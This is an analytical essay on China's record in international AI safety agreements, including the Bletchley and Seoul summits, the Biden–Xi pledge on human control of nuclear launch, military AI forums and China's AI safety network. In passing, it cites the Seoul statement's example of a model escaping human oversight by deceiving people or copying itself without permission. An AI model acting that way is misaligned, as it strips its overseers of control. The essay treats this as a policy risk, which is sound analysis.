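China endorsed a grave description of the dangers of frontier AI when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it committed itself to very little action. The countries that met at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm could come from people misusing the models or from the models acting in ways that their makers did not intend and could not control. The countries worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

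The signatories set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write "respective risk-based policies" at home. They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024, the only date in the text. Most of these undertakings come with a qualification such as "as appropriate" or "national circumstances". The signatories gave AI developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

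The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build and no level of danger at which development should stop. It requires no inspections and sets no deadline for the national policies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, making developers prove some models safe before release, and having governments test models early in training, but left all of this to later summits. The summary does not attribute the proposals to particular countries, so it does not show where China stood on them.

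### The disputed invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China drew criticism from within his own party. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, replied that a serious strategy had to begin with engaging all the leading AI powers, and that all of them had now signed. China's signature disproved the claim that it would never agree to a text, but not Truss's prediction that it would not abide by one. Her prediction is still hard to test because the declaration contains almost nothing that a signatory could break.

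Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Reuters reported that he told the summit China was willing to talk more about AI safety with all sides, and that countries "regardless of their size and scale" had equal rights to develop and use AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, he also called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice, citing the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced two weeks earlier. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive attended the summit. Wu's themes of safety and equal rights are in some tension, because a government that insists on an equal right to develop AI may be reluctant to accept limits on developing it, particularly while it is behind.

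On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies agreed on something more concrete, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models undergo outside tests before and after release, and planned to share the results where they could do so securely. China is not on the list. Wu's ministry said that he had attended the meeting but would not say why China had not agreed to the proposal, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said a day earlier that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. China may have refused to agree to the proposal, or may never have been asked. Of the 28 countries that signed the declaration, 18 are missing from the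 testing list, including India and Brazil.

### Would a China bent on racing have stayed away?

A Chinese government determined to race ahead on AI would have had little reason to refuse the declaration, because signing did not require it to delay a model, open a laboratory to inspectors or change a law. No institution was responsible for checking whether China followed the text, and if it did not, the other signatories would probably have done no more than exclude it from later summits. Compliance is also hard to judge, since each country writes its own policies and almost any Chinese rule on AI could count as compliance.

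China could have stayed away. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reports that a week before the summit, Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, even though Beijing had accepted the invitation. But staying away would have been awkward for Beijing whatever its intentions. Beijing had just published an initiative demanding a larger say for developing countries in governing AI, and skipping the first global summit on AI safety would have undercut it. The other governments would have gone ahead anyway, and Truss could have cited China's absence as proof of her point. Even if China intended to race ahead on AI, staying away would have had only one small benefit, which was that its critics would have had no signed text to quote.

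Every country at the summit signed, so signing does little to distinguish governments that would accept restraint from those that would not. The previous section's illustrative arithmetic gave an unwilling China a 0.8 probability of signing a non-binding declaration. For Bletchley, 0.9 seems closer, and the signature would then raise a 50 percent estimate of China's willingness to only about 51 percent.

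China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is some evidence of its views on AI risk. Beijing could have dismissed talk of catastrophic AI as a Western excuse for holding back countries that developed the technology later, and a government committed to that view would have found it harder to sign. Concordia AI concluded that China had an "appetite" to engage globally on AI. The evidence supports that, but wanting to take part in a discussion doesn't mean that a government wants to restrain itself.

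China also seems to have kept one small promise from the summit. Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts for an international report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences served on the report's advisory panel. This is weak evidence for the good-faith claim, because Beijing had nothing to gain by breaking the promise.

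### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The later summits are a better test because China did not sign everything. South Korea and Britain hosted the next one in May 2024, which began with an online session for leaders. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day, so its absence from the leaders' declaration was not its own choice. In a statement of intent at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders acknowledged the Bletchley testing agreement. The signatories, again ten countries and the EU, planned to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The small group from Bletchley's second day was becoming a lasting arrangement without China. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, but only one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese, and the commitments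 did not apply to the Chinese government.

The ministers' text matters most here. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed on their territory. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that could substantially help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement was not binding either, but it was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

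Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion of AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not among the signatories. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists nineteen governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions. All of them except China adopted the statement, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the British nor the Japanese account explains why China did not.

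China had reason to decline to sign the Seoul statement if it was unwilling to accept restraint, but even a willing China might have declined because it resented its exclusion from the leaders' session. If a willing China would have declined with a probability of 0.4 and an unwilling one with a probability of 0.6, a 50 percent estimate that China is willing would fall to 40 percent. These probabilities are guesses, but with anything like these figures, China's decision not to sign at Seoul lowers the estimate by more than its signature at Bletchley raises it.

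China signed again in Paris in February 2025. Sixty countries adopted the declaration, while the United States and Britain abstained, according to Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. French officials had told CSIS beforehand that safety would be only one of five topics. Britain's abstention shows why China's refusal in Seoul should not be given too much weight. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up one of the first two AI safety institutes, and it would be odd to conclude from its abstention alone that it no longer cared about frontier risks.

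In New Delhi in February 2026, China and the United States were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Russia and Britain also endorsed it. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported that the Indian government's account emphasised national sovereignty and wider access to AI. Because such a wide range of countries endorsed the declaration, China's endorsement is very weak evidence of restraint.

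| Text | Main content on safety | Could China have signed? | Did it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Shared study of risks, separate national policies | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Outside tests of frontier models before and after release | Unclear | No |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 2024 | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | No, the hosts did not invite it | No |
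| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Risk thresholds and outside evaluations | Probably, since it attended | No |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Safety as one topic among several | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Voluntary principles | Yes | Yes |

The host does not explain this pattern, because Britain organised Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul. Wording on development does not explain it either, because the ministers in Seoul also promised to share the benefits of AI fairly and to help developing countries build their own capacity. Beijing might have disliked the ministers' reference to human rights, but the Bletchley Declaration also referred to them.

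The safety content of the texts fits China's choices better. China signed those that describe risks or set out general principles, but it is not among the signatories of those that deal with testing and thresholds. However, the safety content is hard to separate from sovereignty. The Bletchley Declaration let each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances", a phrase that does not appear in the Seoul ministerial statement. Shared thresholds would also give other governments a standard for judging Chinese models. Beijing might refuse them because it wants no limits, or because it wants to set the limits itself.

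China's exclusion would explain its choices almost as well. At both Bletchley and Seoul, the organisers reserved part of the programme for a group that did not include China, and those are the two summits where it left texts unsigned. Six texts are too few to decide between these explanations. A better test would be an agreement on thresholds that China had helped to negotiate from the start, perhaps at the United Nations, its preferred venue. If China refused to sign that too, exclusion would be a much less plausible explanation.

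### Later effects and the charge of pageantry

Singer and colleagues give a reason to value Bletchley regardless of why China signed. They argue that the summit exposed Chinese scientists and officials to new institutions that took testing frontier models seriously. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, and some of China's best-connected AI experts then wanted a Chinese counterpart. Taking part in such meetings also made AI safety a more legitimate subject for Chinese policy, although it still ranked below economic growth.

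A remark Zeng made at the summit supports this account. After hearing about the British and American institutes, he said that every country should have something similar and that they should work together in a network. Seven months later he announced a Chinese AI Safety Network, and CnAISDA followed in February 2025. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* drew the opposite conclusion from the same remark, arguing that the agreements could not be very potent if Zeng still had to lobby for cooperation after governments had signed the declaration.

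Singer and colleagues based their paper on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese-language documents, and their sequence of events is plausible, but it is harder to know how much of it depended on Bletchley. By their own account, a few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s, and prominent Chinese researchers signed two international warnings in the months before the summit. They would probably have noticed the British and American institutes anyway. The exposure also came from attending. If Wu had refused to sign, the Chinese experts would still have met the same people and heard the same ideas, so the argument supports inviting China more than it supports giving weight to its signature. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. They found that, as of June 2025, this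 engagement had not yet led to substantial safety policies at home, such as rigorous evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) is much more critical of the summits. Csernatoni describes them as "pageantry", highly publicized gatherings where leaders produce symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She worries that the display hides the lack of enforceable rules and leaves companies free to choose which norms to follow. She accepts that Bletchley was an important first step, but notes that the declaration did not aim for the enforceable regulation needed to pause frontier development while governments assessed the risks. Her criticism covers the whole series of summits and does not single out China. If she is right, the Bletchley Declaration is poor evidence of any signatory's intentions, including those of Britain and the United States.

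Csernatoni and Singer and colleagues could both be right, because she judges summits by the rules they produce and they look at what participants did at home afterward. Before the Paris summit, she warned that business-friendly topics might push safety aside, and the voluntary principles adopted in New Delhi suggest that she had reason to worry. This barely weakens Singer and colleagues' argument, because the Chinese experts who wanted a safety institute after Bletchley did not depend on the success of later summits.

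## Human control of nuclear launch and military AI in US–China statements

Biden and Xi made a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. In the White House (2024) readout, both men affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The three accounts differ more in the surrounding text than in the nuclear sentence itself.

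| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | Same wording | Same wording |
| Risks of AI | Both leaders want to address the risks and improve safety | Absent from the passage on AI, which mentions only cooperation and "AI for good for all" | Both leaders want to deal with the risks and make AI safer |
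| Military AI | Both leaders want to weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Both leaders want "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The omissions from the main readout look like an editing choice, since the same ministry published the missing wording the same day. If a later Chinese text leaves out a clause, the clause may still appear in another account.

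AI appears only in the passage around the sentence on nuclear weapons, not in the sentence itself. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a brief from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, made the link explicit by adding "instead of AI".

The statement is also more modest than some accounts suggest. It affirms a need, which expresses a shared belief but doesn't specify what either government will do. According to the White House (2024) transcript, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the readout would present the sentence as an agreement, but the sentence doesn't use that word. A Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), described an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would be a much larger undertaking than keeping it out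 of the decision to fire them.

### From Woodside to Lima

The Biden administration had wanted such a statement for at least a year. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House hoped to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. The leaders agreed only to have their experts meet to discuss AI risks. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* found this unsurprising because the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. It also noted that the United States had already committed unilaterally to human control, so Beijing would have gained no new American restraint by agreeing.

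On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said Washington would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI.

The delegates could discuss nuclear command, but neither side's published list included the military officials who run it. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation came from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce.

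The official accounts suggest the talks went badly. The White House (2024) statement records American concern about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), records a "stern stance" on American restrictions against China in AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, was more positive, noting that both governments had set low expectations and that meeting at all was a good sign when relations were so tense.

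Reports conflict on whether the delegations discussed nuclear weapons, and neither official account mentions them. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war, whereas VOV World (2024) suggests that the talks did not reach nuclear decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks. Its source was Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation, speaking at a conference that June. However, the newspaper quotes Chhabra only on the American position and his view that all countries should "sign up to that", and it gives the Chinese rejection in paraphrase. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) repeated the claim in September with the same quotation, so it is not independent confirmation.

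Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same conference. He said China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal, but might be prepared to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. It therefore seems safe to conclude that China had not made the pledge by the summer of 2024 and that American officials found it hesitant, but it is less certain that China refused outright in Geneva.

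In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation" because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. A bilateral statement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. As the chief American negotiator, Sullivan has an interest in making the result look hard-won, but the failure to reach agreement at Woodside was public at the time and fits his account.

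### What the sentence leaves out

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the chain of people and machines that connects the first sign of an attack to the release of a weapon. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. Computers and duty officers judge whether a signal is real, advisers present the options, and a leader decides. Communications links then carry an authenticated order to the crews. The Lima sentence covers one of these steps, the leader's decision.

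AI could enter the chain at several other points without contradicting the Lima sentence. It could sort early-warning sensor data and select which signals an officer sees. It could support decisions by summarising the situation for the leader, predicting the enemy's next move and recommending a response. It could also help with targeting by finding and following the other side's weapons. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI might process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea, which would threaten forces their owners had thought safe. Chinese military writers have worried about the same thing. The United States could use AI to locate China's mobile missiles without contradicting the Lima sentence, but this would give Beijing a reason to fire sooner in a crisis.

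American policy on its own weapons is broader than the Lima statement. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use. That formula would have covered much of early warning and decision support if Biden and Xi had adopted it in Lima.

### The argument that the pledge was cheap

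Sceptics can argue that neither government wanted to hand launch decisions to a machine anyway. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of it. A year earlier, an expert interviewed by Breaking Defense had said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Xi chairs the commission that commands China's nuclear forces, and an automatic system would take the launch decision away from him. China has also pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and if it means that, it has less need for a system built for speed.

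This premise is probably true today but may not remain so. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that could reportedly launch missiles if the leadership had been killed or incapacitated. If American AI became good enough to find China's mobile missiles and command posts, Beijing might one day be tempted to build a similar system. Keeping its 2024 promise, which required no sacrifice at the time, would then mean giving up something it wanted.

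Nobody can check whether the pledge is being kept, which is the sceptics' best point. Launch software is among the most closely guarded state secrets. Sullivan himself writes that counting algorithms, or working out everything an algorithm can do, is very different from counting missiles and warheads. An inspector who saw a human at a console in Beijing would still not know whether the system could launch without that person's approval. No foreign government could punish a breach it could not detect.

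The sceptics' remaining premise is that neither government has defined "control". It could mean that a person gives the order, that a person can cancel an order the machine has given, or only that a person wrote the rules in advance. Most readers would assume that a person gives the order, but a government that only had a person write the rules could still claim that humans controlled the decision. Xinhua's wording reduces this ambiguity a little because it contrasts human control with control by AI, but a news brief doesn't bind the Chinese government.

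Given these premises, the pledge provides almost no evidence about the restraint claim. A China determined to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible would still want to keep humans in charge of its missiles, and could do so without slowing any AI training.

### The argument that the pledge was informative

The pledge may still be evidence of China's intent on nuclear weapons. Both countries would suffer terribly from an accidental nuclear war, and statements between parties with shared interests can be credible even when making them requires no sacrifice. If Washington wrongly believed that Chinese missiles would launch automatically, it might feel pressure to destroy them first in a crisis, so Beijing has a strong reason to correct that mistake.

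Even a dishonest Chinese government would have less reason than one might expect to lie about having an automatic retaliation system. Such a system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that had built one for deterrence would want to advertise it. But governments don't always follow this logic. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret throughout the Cold War, perhaps because it reassured Soviet leaders. A government might also automate for speed and deny it to avoid alarming its neighbours. The shared interest in avoiding accidents makes the pledge more believable but not certain.

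An observer can learn little from a pledge even when it is believable. Suppose the observer is already 95 percent sure that China intends to keep humans in charge of launch. Suppose also that China would make the statement with a probability of 0.9 if it has that intention and only 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which is respectable for a statement that was so easy to make. Yet the observer's confidence rises only from 95 to about 98 percent, because there was little doubt to remove. The numbers are illustrative, but sceptics and defenders of the pledge could both accept them and still disagree about whether to stress the small rise in confidence or the ratio.

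Beijing's earlier resistance is the other main argument for taking the pledge seriously, since governments do not usually spend a year avoiding a statement that means nothing to them. The Lowy Institute identifies the pledge as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely mirrored the one from Woodside, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) calls it a "big victory" for Biden.

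But what China's resistance shows about its intent depends on why it resisted. If China had held out because it wanted the option of automated launch, its agreement would be a real concession. Sullivan gives a different explanation. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap", and his essay also cites the awkwardness with Russia. If he is right, Beijing became more willing to agree in writing with Washington between Woodside and Lima, but its plans for its missiles may not have changed.

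Even so, Beijing accepted an American proposal on a military subject it had previously avoided, at some risk of annoying Moscow. This is modest evidence that narrow AI agreements with China are possible. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit it disliked, and it has little bearing on the good-faith claim, because China has had little incentive to break the pledge. In Lima, Sullivan called the sentence a start and said he was not projecting any further steps, which would be up to the Chinese.

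### Keeping the letter of the pledge

A state could affirm human control of nuclear launch and then make two changes to its nuclear forces. It could adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. It could also let an AI system decide which sensor readings amount to a warning. The state would still comply with the literal wording of its pledge, because a human leader would give every order.

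Simple arithmetic shows how little that human control might be worth. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, fires and reflections of sunlight, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average. Suppose also that the AI catches 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 10,000. It will then raise a false alarm about once every ten years and a true one about once every thousand, so when an alarm reaches the leader, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 percent.

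An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detection, checking and the transmission of orders use up much of that time. A leader may have only ten minutes to decide, with little time to ask for other evidence and a screen showing that the warning system is almost never wrong. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and judged it false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. He could make that judgement because he knew what the system had detected. If an AI system passes on only a conclusion and a confidence score, the next person in his position may have no grounds to doubt it.

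The danger in this example comes more from launch on warning than from AI. The same arithmetic applies to older software and tired humans, and a good AI filter might well raise fewer false alarms than either. A state that waited to confirm a nuclear explosion before retaliating could use the same AI with much less risk. The example is therefore not an argument for banning AI from early warning, but it does show that a state can keep a pledge about the final decision while making changes that make an accidental war more likely.

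China may be making the first of the two changes. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, again claimed that China was making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before an enemy's first strike detonated. The Arms Control Association notes that Chinese statements fall short of confirming this. The report also disclosed that China had test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, a month after Lima, which suggested that it could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly. Faster launch does not breach the pledge, and the United States has long kept a similar option for itself. It is much less clear whether China uses AI in its warning systems. The Washington Times wrote in 2024 that it was unknown how China would use AI in nuclear command and control.

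### China's other choices on military AI

China's conduct in other forums helps show whether it accepted the Lima sentence as a first step or as the most it would agree to. The closest comparison is with the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, China joined the United States and dozens of others in endorsing a general call for responsible military use of AI. China also attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not sign the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" it produced. According to Fortune (2024), the Blueprint was not legally binding but stated that it was essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

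Two months later, China accepted the Lima sentence. The difference between the texts may explain its choice. "All actions" would naturally include filtering warnings and preparing options, while "the decision" covers a single moment. If the wording was the reason, China was willing to promise human control over the final decision but not over the steps leading to it. But the Blueprint covered military AI in general, so China may have objected to another part of it. About 40 of the 100 countries present did not adopt it either, according to GZERO Media, and few of them can have been protecting a nuclear arsenal. China may also have preferred to give its agreement to Biden in person, where it would get more in return.

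In December 2025, a year after Lima, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, a subject the Lima statement had left out. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. China abstained, and the United States voted against. A Chinese vote in favour would have been good evidence that Beijing wanted to extend the Lima principle, since most countries voted that way and the resolution had no means of enforcement. The abstention counts slightly against the view that Lima was a first step, though China was less hostile to the text than the United States, which had asked China for the Lima sentence.

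China has long supported restrictions in principle on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, but it has defined these weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it listed five characteristics of fully autonomous lethal weapons, including that no human intervenes at any point in the task, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and that it learns and extends its own functions beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the description. China was one of 11 countries that abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4.

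The weakest evidence is China's absence from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. China had obvious reasons to stay out of an American project, whatever it thought of the contents. The declaration's first version had a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the revised text that November, so China's absence is no longer evidence of its view on human control of nuclear launch.

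China's decision not to join the final declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, is also hard to interpret. The United States did not join either, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending did.

China made similar choices at the civilian AI summits, where it signed general principles but was missing from more specific texts. Exclusion explains less of its record on military AI, because China was present in Seoul and at the United Nations. Military secrecy is a better explanation. A government that expects its forces to rely on AI in a war over Taiwan would want to avoid precise limits even if it intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

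### The 2026 dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

At the White House in September 2026, Xi repeated the Lima language on human control and applied it more broadly. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese readout quoted Xi telling Trump that the two sides could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". The two governments also agreed on the channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

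In a May commentary, Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledged that the Geneva talks had "failed to deliver meaningful progress" and that former American officials were among those who doubted the dialogue before it began. It still supported talks, because American models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades and Chinese models would probably soon do the same. In 2024 the American delegation raised concerns about runaway AI, which the Chinese side thought theoretical, but a tool that can break into either country's banks is harder to dismiss.

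Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the understanding in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

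The first of these commitments would cover a drone choosing whether to fire at a truck, but the other two probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima sentence, since an officer who watches a screen is involved. If Beijing accepted even the narrowest version, it went well beyond Lima, because both militaries want autonomy in conventional war. The Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. A pledge that limited such plans would be much better evidence of restraint than one about nuclear launch.

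The published Chinese wording does not mention military decisions. Rediff cites Xinhua's report that Xi proposed joint work to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi após întâlnirea cu Trump* carry the same line. This was a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both men had agreed on. None of the three reports quotes Chinese text confirming the military wording.

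This silence does not amount to a denial, because in Lima the main Chinese readout also left out the clause on military AI, and the ministry's spokesperson supplied it a few hours later. Xi's broad phrase is also compatible with Bessent's account, since AI that always remains under human control could not launch military operations by itself. But a general phrase that Xi uses at every meeting is not a commitment about weapons, and Bessent, a finance minister speaking on television, is a weak source for one. Until Beijing publishes the military wording, the understanding is better evidence of how Washington interpreted the talks than of what China accepted.

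Trump's account was even less precise. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work together on "reasonable regulations", while also insisting that "whoever wins SI wins". The White House did not respond to a request for further comment. Veja reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides also still had to settle the details of the incident channel, and expected them to do so within days.

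China's response to export controls was more encouraging in Shenzhen than in Geneva in 2024. There, the Chinese delegation answered American concerns about AI with complaints about the controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still asked for cooperation on AI security. He had other reasons to be agreeable, since he was hosting the summit and wanted things from Trump on trade and Taiwan. But if Beijing regarded AI safety talks only as a way to get chip controls lifted, that week would have been a natural time to abandon them.

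## China's AI safety bodies

An AI safety institute can be better evidence of a government's intent than a signature on a declaration. The government has to decide how much money, staff and authority to give the institute, and a government that wants its companies to move as fast as possible has reason to keep it weak. China's national body, CnAISDA, is a network of existing organisations. Its members, rather than the network itself, test AI models.

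### From scientists' warnings to a national body

Singer and colleagues date the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic AI risks in Chinese policy to 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue Lan, now one of CnAISDA's leading figures, chaired the advisory body that published them.

In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October several of China's most prominent AI scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for global action against uncontrolled frontier development. Some of them were equally blunt in China. Andrew Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to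 create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference held by BAAI, the Beijing AI academy, publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute in response to comments from Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. A month later the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, and called for the AI safety (or security) supervision system mentioned earlier.

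The resolution did not specify which risks the system should address. It listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer referred to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province went further in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The explainer carries more authority than a provincial official's article, so the resolution is weak evidence that the leadership was worried about losing control of AI, though it gave advocates of a safety institute an official text to quote.

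Several groups then seemed to compete to become that institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In September Zeng Yi, who had already announced his own Chinese AI Safety Network, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. The contest suggests that much of the pressure for an institute came from experts and their institutions, and that the leadership decided late. It also helps explain why CnAISDA was set up as a network, which spared the government from choosing a winner.

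### The launch in Paris and the Politburo session

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special envoy, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended, describes the government delegation as low-key. Fu Ying, by then a former vice minister, publicly presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to the other institutes.

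China had a diplomatic reason to want an AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and interprets CnAISDA as an attempt to "take a seat at the table". A government with no interest in restraint could have created CnAISDA for the same reason.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris nevertheless went further than China needed to for a place in international talks. It proposed that the United Nations should be the central platform for governing AI, that the safety institutes should share what they learned, and that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also raised the possibility of catastrophic or existential risks, which by then not every country still did. France and India had announced their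 own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control, so China could have left the subject out too if it had only wanted to fit in.

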